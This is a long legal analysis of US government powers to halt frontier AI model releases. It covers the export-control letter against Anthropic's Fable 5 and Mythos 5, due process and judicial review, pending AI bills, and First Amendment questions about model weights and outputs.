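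Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, and that CAISI, not BIS, was responsible for assessing models (S&P Global, 2026).

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter asking for his evidence, his legal authority and his criteria for lifting the restrictions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July.

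On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, which Fortune (2026) put at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Anthropic continued to consult the government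 about which additional partners could use Mythos 5.

### How a letter can impose a licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls an export by publishing a rule that identifies the item and the countries for which exporters need a licence. Its January 2025 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* did this for the non-public weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

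The bureau can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence from the moment the company receives it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, officials regularly use these unpublished letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Kessler told the House committee that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences.

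Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and lists telling a person that a licence is required as an example. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

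The Act also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. For example, giving the model's weights to an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco who is a French citizen can legally count as sending them to France.

A company has few ways to challenge an export-control letter. The Act exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings, licensing and judicial review. Penalties are the main exception. BIS therefore did not have to invite public comments or give Anthropic a hearing before imposing the licence requirement, and Anthropic could not have asked a judge to set the order aside as arbitrary under the ordinary standard.

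Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their legal authority. The federal appeals court in San Francisco relied on the availability of such claims in *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), when it upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export law. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared a claim that an agency exceeded its authority to a "Hail Mary pass". The challenger usually has to show that the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute, not that it misread an unclear word.

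### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Rozenshtein called the legal basis for the order "plausible" but distinguished three things the government might be trying to control. The model's weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.

The government could instead try to control dangerous outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a foreign user might receive controlled technology if the model explained how to build a cyberweapon. This theory would support a ban on particular answers more easily than a ban on all prompts, including harmless ones. To justify the broader ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the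 dangerous answers.

The most far-reaching part of Lutnick's order restricted access to the models themselves. BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on American servers was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought the bureau lacked it.

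*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review* blog, argues that a user who sends Fable 5 a question never sees its weights or source code, so Anthropic has not released the technology to that user. The government might answer that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which is sometimes possible, but the regulations do not treat giving someone the finished program inside the United States as a deemed export. The comparison helps Anthropic, but the company has weakened it by repeatedly warning that foreign laboratories have used its models' answers to copy their abilities.

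The order's worldwide scope is also hard to defend under the regulation on military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that models with strong hacking abilities could pose a real risk if foreign spies used them, but found no precedent for using that risk to restrict every foreign person in every country. The government could argue that a customer in Canada might pass the model's answers to someone in China, but by that reasoning the regulation's list of countries would hardly limit the bureau.

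The four House members also questioned the procedure under the other provision, asking whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. The department could reply that interim controls exist for dangers that cannot wait. But if nobody had started that process for these models, a challenger could point to a specific requirement that officials had ignored. That would probably give the challenger a better chance in court than disputing the meaning of "release". A judge might also ask, under the major questions doctrine, whether Congress had clearly given the department this much control over AI.

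In these sources, the only lawsuit against the order came from Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and had built its product with Fable 5. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the halt cut off the company's developers in Canada. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the restrictions.

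Anthropic never joined the suit, even though losing its newest models gave it an obvious injury to claim in court. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier and was already fighting the government over a Pentagon ban on its products. Negotiation may have looked faster. A developer with a good legal argument may still prefer to settle with an agency that can restrict its next model.

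That dependence makes political favouritism harder to detect. Rozenshtein reported that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. Neither fact proves that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the government published no reasons.

### Using the same power against Model M

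If Lutnick sent a similar letter on 14 April 2027, the day before Model M's planned release, the developer could still offer the model to American citizens and permanent residents, provided it could keep everyone else out. Export law does not clearly let the Commerce Department stop a purely domestic release.

In practice, the letter would probably stop the whole launch unless the developer had prepared for it. The developer of a consumer app would have to check the citizenship or immigration status of millions of people. Business customers would have to exclude their foreign employees, including those who reached the model indirectly through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies after the June order to find out which of their foreign staff and automated systems used the models. An export order will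 become less effective as a veto over domestic releases as more developers and customers build such checks.

Excluding foreigners could also make Model M less safe. If the letter covered the developer's foreign engineers, as the June letter did, it might lose some of the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 only after two weeks.

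The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that export controls work only where officials can monitor a physical bottleneck. This objection is weak for the June halt, because Anthropic controlled the servers and switched off both models within hours, but it is much stronger for a model with published weights.

The export regulations also exclude technology and software made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Once Model M's weights were freely available online, this exclusion would put them outside the department's authority. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that the exclusion might also protect Fable 5, since the public could use it widely. That argument seems less convincing because Anthropic never let the public copy the model.

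A letter that arrives before the developer publishes the weights is a harder case. The department could argue that unpublished weights are still controlled technology, and that posting them online would send them abroad. The developer could answer that the exclusion exists to protect publication, and that requiring a licence would defeat that purpose. Courts faced a related conflict over encryption software in the 1990s.

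The FRONTIER Act's limit on other federal restrictions might not prevent another order like the one in June, because Lutnick based that order on the risk from foreign military intelligence, not on an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's later draft bill would do more to prevent such an order by barring every other department and agency from suspending a model.

The export power also pressures companies to cooperate with the voluntary reviews that Trump's June executive order created. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's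 *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It did so at the government's request. In April 2027, the developer of Model M might agree to a similar delay to avoid receiving its own letter.

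## Hearings, proof and the role of courts

The June order against Anthropic's models came without a hearing or published reasons, and no judge ruled on it. Export law permits this because it exempts most decisions from the usual procedures. An AI statute without such an exemption would protect developers better. Even if the statute included one, the Fifth Amendment would bar the federal government from taking "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and courts apply that rule to companies.

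A developer's claim to a hearing depends partly on whether the law allows release by default or requires a licence first. If a model may be sold unless the government stops it, a blocking order takes away a freedom the developer already has, whereas a developer who needs a licence has only an application. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that to have a property interest in a government benefit, a person must have a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, not just a hope of getting it. A statute would create such a claim by requiring the Commerce Department to license any model that passes stated tests. If the statute said only that the department "may" license a model, an applicant would have a much weaker claim to a hearing.

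### A hearing before the order or after it

Courts usually decide what procedure is due by applying the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld this. It weighed how much he stood to lose, how likely the procedure was to produce a mistake that a better one would prevent, and how much the better procedure would burden the government, including any harm from delay.

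Model M's developer would lose sales every day of a delay, and perhaps its lead over competitors. The risk of error is also high. Eldridge's case depended on routine reports from doctors, whereas experts disagree about how to test frontier models, and an alarming result may have an innocent explanation. When Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws, Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same ones. An agency might learn of such an explanation in a day by showing the developer its evidence and asking for a response.

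The weight of the government's interest in the due process balance depends on how much time it has before the release. Suppose testers report on 10 March 2027 that Model M gives useful help with a biological weapon. The developer cannot lawfully release the model until 15 April, so the Commerce Department has five weeks to share the evidence, hear the developer and decide. If it withheld the report and served an order without warning on 14 April, a judge would probably find a violation of due process.

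If the report arrived on 14 April and the developer was about to publish the model's weights, a hearing could follow the order. The Supreme Court has long let officials act before a hearing in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

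The later hearing has to be prompt. *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) allowed up to 90 days for a hearing and decision after regulators suspended a banker, but a grand jury had already charged him with a crime, which gave some assurance that the suspension was justified. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court held it unconstitutional for New York to suspend a horse trainer for 15 days under a law that would have let the whole suspension pass before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

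A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act falls between these cases. No grand jury or other outside body has to agree with the Secretary first. But if Model M's developer asked for a hearing on the day it received the order, the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days, and the order could last at most 45 days. A court would probably accept that timetable, though it might expect a faster decision if the developer showed that the delay was causing serious damage.

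The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when an agency acts without a hearing. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply-chain risk. In *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026), Raul, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, writes that the company's legal claims included denial of due process and arbitrary government action. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the administration's ban on government use of Claude while the case continued, but delayed her order for seven days so that the government could appeal (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). Lin found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to answer the accusations and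 had not considered milder measures, according to Banker.bg's *Американски съд отмени решението на Белия дом да включи Anthropic в черния* (2026).

The government did better in Washington, where a federal appeals panel declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. In the final rulings, one court permanently blocked a designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Judges are likely to give the government more freedom over what it buys than over what a company may sell to everyone else. The developer of Model M would therefore have a stronger claim to a hearing than Anthropic had against the Pentagon.

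### What an agency would have to prove

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must usually give a company written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before suspending its licence. The agency can skip this step if the company acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. An imminent biological threat would fit the second exception.

A developer applying for approval has limited protection against delay. The agency must finish its proceedings within a reasonable time, and a court can order it to act, but courts rarely do so quickly. If a frontier model cannot be released without approval, Congress would protect the developer better by setting a deadline and stating what happens if the agency misses it.

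Developers would normally need no licence under the FRONTIER Act, so the bill has its own procedures. The Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind a provisional order (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If the Secretary had published methods for assessing a risk, a final order would need a technical assessment using those methods, but a provisional order would not. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it and describe any fix that could remove the danger. The developer could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days, which may be more useful than the right to a hearing if the model's flaw can be fixed.

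At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington compared this standard to the probable cause police need for an arrest. If a judge applied that meaning to the bill, the Secretary could block Model M with evidence well short of showing that a disaster was more likely than not.

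A low standard of proof makes sense for a 45-day order against a possible catastrophe. It is harder to justify for a final order that the Secretary can renew indefinitely, because by then the department has had time to run more tests. Congress could require stronger evidence at each renewal.

### How closely a judge would look

A judge reviewing a final order would ask whether it was arbitrary or capricious. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must consider the important parts of a problem and connect the evidence to its decision. It must also defend the order on the grounds it gave when it issued the order. For example, if the Commerce Secretary blocked Model M over biological weapons, the Secretary could not defend the order in court by citing hacking instead.

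Judges defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanent storage of certain nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, although this was uncertain. A prediction that Model M would help an inexperienced attacker is similar. The judge would not rerun the tests, and would probably uphold the order if qualified evaluators had run sensible ones and the Secretary had addressed contrary results.

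Suppose, however, that the department's own testing office considered Model M's safeguards strong. The bill would let the Secretary overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security, who only has to be consulted. But a court would have little reason to defer to the Secretary's expertise if the Secretary had ignored the department's experts, so the Secretary would need to explain the disagreement.

Until 2024, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still leave some choices to an agency.

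If the Secretary claimed that "imminent" covered any existing danger, however distant the disaster, a judge could simply reject that reading. The judge would defer to the Secretary on whether Model M can guide someone through a laboratory procedure, because that is a question of fact. The hardest issue is how likely a disaster must be for the risk to count as "material". One judge might treat this as a choice Congress left to the Secretary, and another as a legal threshold that courts should set. Congress could settle the issue by stating who sets the threshold.

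The Administrative Procedure Act requires a trial-like hearing, with witnesses and cross-examination, only if another statute calls for a decision "on the record". The FRONTIER Act provides for an "expedited hearing" but doesn't use those words. In 1989 the appeals court in Washington let the Environmental Protection Agency choose an informal procedure under a similarly vague law because it deferred to the agency's reading. Since *Loper Bright* ended that deference, a developer that wanted to cross-examine the department's testers could ask a judge to decide independently whether the FRONTIER Act requires a trial-like hearing.

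### Evidence the developer cannot see

Some of the evidence against Model M might be classified, such as an intercepted message from a terrorist group or a secret test at a weapons laboratory. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site. The appeals court in Washington held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before the order, but that the government could keep the classified evidence secret.

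The FRONTIER Act goes further than *Ralls*, perhaps by accident, because its requirement to hand over all the information behind an order has no exception for secrets. Elsewhere, the bill allows a classified annex for Congress and national-security redactions in published orders. A Secretary with classified evidence might have to reveal it, leave it out of the case, or ask a judge to read an exception into the law. The sponsors could solve the problem by providing for unclassified summaries and for lawyers with security clearances. A summary would have to do more than call the model dangerous. It would need to make a claim specific enough for the developer's engineers to check and the developer to answer, such as that the model helped testers fix a failed step in growing a named pathogen.

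The bill's limits on early lawsuits also leave a gap. The developer could challenge the constitutionality of the emergency power while a provisional order was in force, but the text does not clearly cover a narrower complaint that the Secretary had used a valid power unfairly, for instance by withholding notice when there was time to give it. Under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts expect a very clear statement from Congress before they accept that a law bars constitutional claims, so a judge would probably look for a way to hear the complaint.

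### Daily fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. After a hearing before one of its own judges, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and deter, as common-law damages could be, and the claim resembled a traditional fraud case.

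The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem because the Attorney General would have to sue in federal court to collect its fines of up to $10 million a day. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), a jury would probably decide whether the developer had broken the order, and the judge would set the fine. The jury could not decide whether Model M was dangerous, because the bill bars anyone from re-examining a final order's validity in an enforcement case. The Supreme Court allowed a similar restriction on challenges to wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), where companies had another way to challenge the controls in court.

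Some provisional orders lack that other route. If the developer disobeyed one and it lapsed without a final order, the government could still seek fines, even though no court had reviewed the evidence behind the order. The bill also allows prison sentences for wilful violations. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a defendant must have had some meaningful chance of judicial review before the government uses an administrative order as a central part of a criminal case. The sponsors should let a defendant challenge a lapsed provisional order.

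Homeland Security would find it harder to defend the AI Kill Switch Act's fines of up to $20 million a day if its own officials imposed them. It could cite *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which allowed workplace-safety fines without a jury because Congress had created duties that the common law did not recognise. *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision, and a duty to shut down an AI system is certainly new. But fines this large are plainly meant to punish and deter, so suing in court would be safer.

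None of this entitles the developer to a jury trial before a suspension. An order to stop selling Model M resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without juries.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge to approve a suspension before it began. The company had promoted the bill in Congress since the summer, according to Report's *В США начали продвигать законопроект о блокировке ИИ* (2026), and Politico obtained a copy in October 2026. The fullest English account of Politico's story is Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

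Under Anthropic's draft, the government could seek to block a model's release only over a foreseeable and imminent danger. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage, or involve the death or severe injury of more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, the creation of a biological weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control. These causes are narrower than the FRONTIER Act's. A developer could release a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon, however many people the weapon might kill, unless one of the listed causes also applied.

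Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would check developers and their models periodically. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department. A Russian account, *Anthropic предложила запретить властям США блокировать ИИ-модели без решения суда*, describes the 72 hours as running from the end of the evaluation. If that is right, an evaluator that found such a danger on the first day of a month-long review could wait more than a month to report it. The 72 hours should start when the evaluator identifies the danger.

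The department could not suspend the model on its own, even if it agreed that disaster was imminent. It would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to do so. No other department or official could suspend the model's development, release or internal use either.

The law Anthropic drafted would regulate the company itself, as The News International pointed out. Anthropic would also benefit from the law's limits on officials, since an official's letter caused it to lose access to two models in June. These interests are a good reason to examine the details, but they do not show that the thresholds, which resemble those in California law and the FRONTIER Act, are unusually generous to the company. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls the document an early, private draft, so its terms may change.

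Anthropic had considered a more flexible system a few months earlier. Its June framework (Anthropic, 2026) listed court enforcement as one of several ways to prevent an agency from abusing its power. For imminent dangers, it suggested either faster lawsuits or temporary agency orders that would end unless a court upheld them within a set period. The reported draft leaves out the temporary orders.

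Another safeguard in the framework would let the agency act only on specified failures, such as a missing evaluation, or on a finding of significant risk by the developer or its evaluator, and not on its own assessment of risk. If Congress adopted that rule, secret evidence that a terrorist group planned to use Model M might not be enough to start a case. Business Today's account suggests the draft would let Commerce officials make their own determination, which would be a sensible change.

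### Cases a judge can decide

Article III of the Constitution limits federal judges to deciding "cases" and "controversies". They can settle a dispute between parties by applying a legal standard, but they cannot run a government programme. In *Hayburn's Case* (1792), several justices objected to a law that made judges assess veterans' pension claims and then let the Secretary of War and Congress revise the results. A court's judgment must bind the executive rather than merely advise it.

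Licensing raised the same problem in the early days of radio. Congress had let a court in Washington replace the radio commission's licensing decisions with whatever it thought just. In *Federal Radio Commission v. General Electric* (1930), the Supreme Court refused to hear a dispute over a station's licence because the lower court had acted as a second licensing agency. Congress then limited judges to deciding legal questions and whether evidence supported the commission's findings. The Supreme Court accepted that arrangement in 1933.

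Anthropic's draft should pass this test. The Commerce Department would sue one developer, the developer would oppose it, and the judge would apply the statute's definition of danger. The next proposal would almost certainly fail:

> No developer may release a covered model until a judge finds that the release would serve the public interest.

To apply a "public interest" standard, the judge would have to weigh medical research against job losses, or cheaper software against the risk of fraud, with no opposing party and no real legal standard. A precise safety test would help, since judges have long granted citizenship to applicants who meet statutory conditions, even when nobody objects. But if the judge also had to design the tests and monitor every update to Model M, the court would again be doing an agency's job.

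Senator Ted Cruz has said he prefers "independent judges", but that phrase leaves important choices open, and the bill he is drafting with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar does not yet settle them. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have to block models, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

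If Cruz means ordinary federal judges, independence is easy to secure because they serve for life and Congress cannot cut their pay. They could approve a block in advance, as in Anthropic's draft, or review one afterwards. If he means specialists inside a new agency, calling them judges would not give them the same protection. They would need valid appointments, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* a President could probably dismiss them if they had the final say over releases. Klobuchar wants developers to test and verify models with government experts. The senators could combine their ideas by having agency experts run the tests and life-tenured judges decide contested cases.

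### How fast a court could stop Model M

A court can block a release within hours. If the Commerce Department sued on 12 April 2027, three days before the planned release, a judge could issue a temporary restraining order that day under the federal rules, without hearing from the developer if there was no time. The order would last up to 14 days, and the judge could extend it once for the same period, until 10 May. To keep blocking the release after that, the department would normally need a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the developer.

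Merger law already combines a waiting period with this kind of lawsuit. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait at least 30 days. To stop the deal, officials generally have to persuade a judge.

The usual standard for an injunction is poorly suited to rare disasters. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A 1 per cent chance that Model M would contribute to thousands of deaths might not qualify, even though many people would consider that risk unacceptable. Congress can set a different standard if it does so clearly. The FRONTIER Act does this for government suits to enforce an existing emergency order. The judge would have to order compliance without asking whether the violation would cause irreparable harm.

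Congress could also create a panel for AI similar to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Chief Justice assigns 11 regular federal judges to that court to hear secret requests for national-security surveillance. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start the surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. Judges on an AI panel would become familiar with the technology and could handle classified evidence.

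A procedure for reviewing model releases should let the developer be heard, rather than copy the surveillance court's usual practice of hearing only the government. Surveillance requires secrecy because a suspect who knew about a wiretap would stop talking. The developer of Model M already knows that the government is reviewing the model, and its engineers may be best able to spot a flawed test. Hearing only one side would also make mistakes more likely, which counts against a procedure under *Mathews*.

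### When an agency order makes sense

Judges have less technical knowledge than a good testing office. They can appoint their own experts, but finding one without industry ties could take longer than the emergency allows. The Commerce Department could spend the whole 45-day notice period studying Model M, then have to explain the results to a judge who first heard of the model that morning.

A judge's mistaken refusal to block a release would matter most if the developer was about to publish the model's weights. An appeals court could cut off paid access the next day, but it could not recall published weights. There is therefore a good case for letting the department act before a judge rules when publication is hours away.

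Court approval better protects a developer from a vindictive Secretary, because the President cannot fire the judge. It does not stop a Secretary from protecting a favoured company by never filing a case, and Anthropic's draft would make this problem worse by preventing every other official from acting. Congress could let a second official, such as the Attorney General, file cases in the same court, though a President could still order both officials not to file.

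A better arrangement would let the Commerce Secretary issue a short emergency order on written evidence, but the order would lapse unless the department asked a court within seven days to extend it. The judge would then hear both sides and decide by a fixed date whether to continue the block. The department could act quickly enough to stop weights from being published, but it could not hold back Model M for 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The Supreme Court required prompt judicial review of film censorship for similar reasons in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

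## Free speech limits on blocking a release

The censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* restricted films, which are plainly speech, but it is less clear whether an order against Model M would restrict speech. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech", and its protection may differ for the model's source code, its weights, a hosted service and the answers users receive. If a release involves speech, a court must also decide how strong a reason the government needs to block it.

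### Source code and weights

Courts began treating computer code as speech in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel added that much software is not expressive. Its opinion is not binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

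*Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, involved an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

That qualification decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, had posted a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea it conveyed. The appeals court in Washington took a similar view of the same copyright law in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022). That court's view matters most for AI because the FRONTIER Act would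 send challenges to Washington.

A February 2026 ruling is less favourable to developers. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give them to anyone without a manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court in Philadelphia that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company lost because its complaint did not give enough facts to show that its files were expressive. In its August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech.

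The source code used to train Model M has a good claim to protection, since engineers read and discuss it. The weights are harder to classify, because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which supports government approval of AI releases, compares weights to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people rarely read.

But the Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because of what players see and hear, even though people don't read a game's object code either. If Model M's answers are speech, its weights might deserve protection as the means of producing them. The developer could also try to supply the facts missing from the gun case, for example by showing that researchers study weights to learn how a model represents ideas.

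### Hosted access and the model's answers

A developer that sells access to a model without releasing its weights provides customers only with the model's answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. A developer makes comparable choices when it trains a model to refuse certain requests or to discuss politics in a particular tone. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a concurrence, questioned whether a company is still making an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide what content to remove.

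In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia had sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become obsessed with one of its chatbots, killed himself. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She wrote that the company had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", but that she let the company defend its users' right to receive it. Those two positions are hard to reconcile unless the output might still turn out to be speech.

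The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case will not produce an appeals ruling on the question. A Georgia state court has suggested that AI output could be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protection based on listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the readers' rights, regardless of what rights the foreign authors had. By that reasoning, users could have a right to receive Model M's output even though the model has no opinions of its own.

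In a 2025 paper that Mark and Scher cite, David Atkinson and two colleagues reply that speech requires someone who intends to communicate. The developer never sees most of the model's answers, and the user doesn't know in advance what it will write. If nobody is speaking, they argue, there is no speech for a listener to claim a right to. Mark and Scher take a middle position, expecting courts to protect people who use a model to express themselves without giving the model any rights.

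The middle position seems most likely to prevail for written answers, but Model M may also send commands to other computers. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a program generated buy and sell instructions that its sellers expected customers to follow without using their own judgment. The federal appeals court in New York held that instructions used in this way were not protected speech. A command that an AI agent sends to a server is even less like a conversation. The government would therefore find it easier to defend an order based on Model M's ability to hack than one based on its answers to users about viruses.

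### What the government would have to show

The same test result could justify a block under one standard and fail under another.

| How the court sees the block | What the government must show | Likely result for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on what the model can do | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary | Block probably stands if the tests are sound |
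| A limit on what the model says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction | Uncertain, even for help with weapons |
| A ban on publishing information | Near-certain, immediate and irreparable harm | Block probably falls |

The first standard comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government needed people to keep their cards for administrative reasons unrelated to his message. The Commerce Department could similarly argue that it was blocking Model M because the model could break into power stations, regardless of the opinions it expressed.

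The U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar standard in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). It assumed without deciding that the law against TikTok's Chinese owner restricted speech, but upheld it because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting the data of 170 million Americans, an aim that did not depend on what anyone said in a video. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data. The Court replied that it owed "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, especially on national security.

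That deference would help the government defend a ban on Model M before anyone had misused it. But the justices called their decision inherently narrow, and they relied on China's control over the app and the amount of data it collected, whereas Model M's developer is American. The Court was also deferring to an Act of Congress backed by a long public record, and it might defer less to a Commerce Secretary who had studied the model for a few weeks. The Court's deference was controversial even in TikTok's case, and the law scholar Erwin Chemerinsky criticised it in the ABA Journal.

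An order blocking a model over biological weapons risk might not qualify for the *O'Brien* standard. Testers usually ask a model questions and grade its answers, so the model fails because of the content of those answers. The Supreme Court considered the TikTok law content neutral partly because the company could not escape it by changing its speech. Model M's developer might escape the block by training the model to refuse questions about pathogens. A chance to fix the model makes the order look less like a punishment, but it also suggests that the order depends on content.

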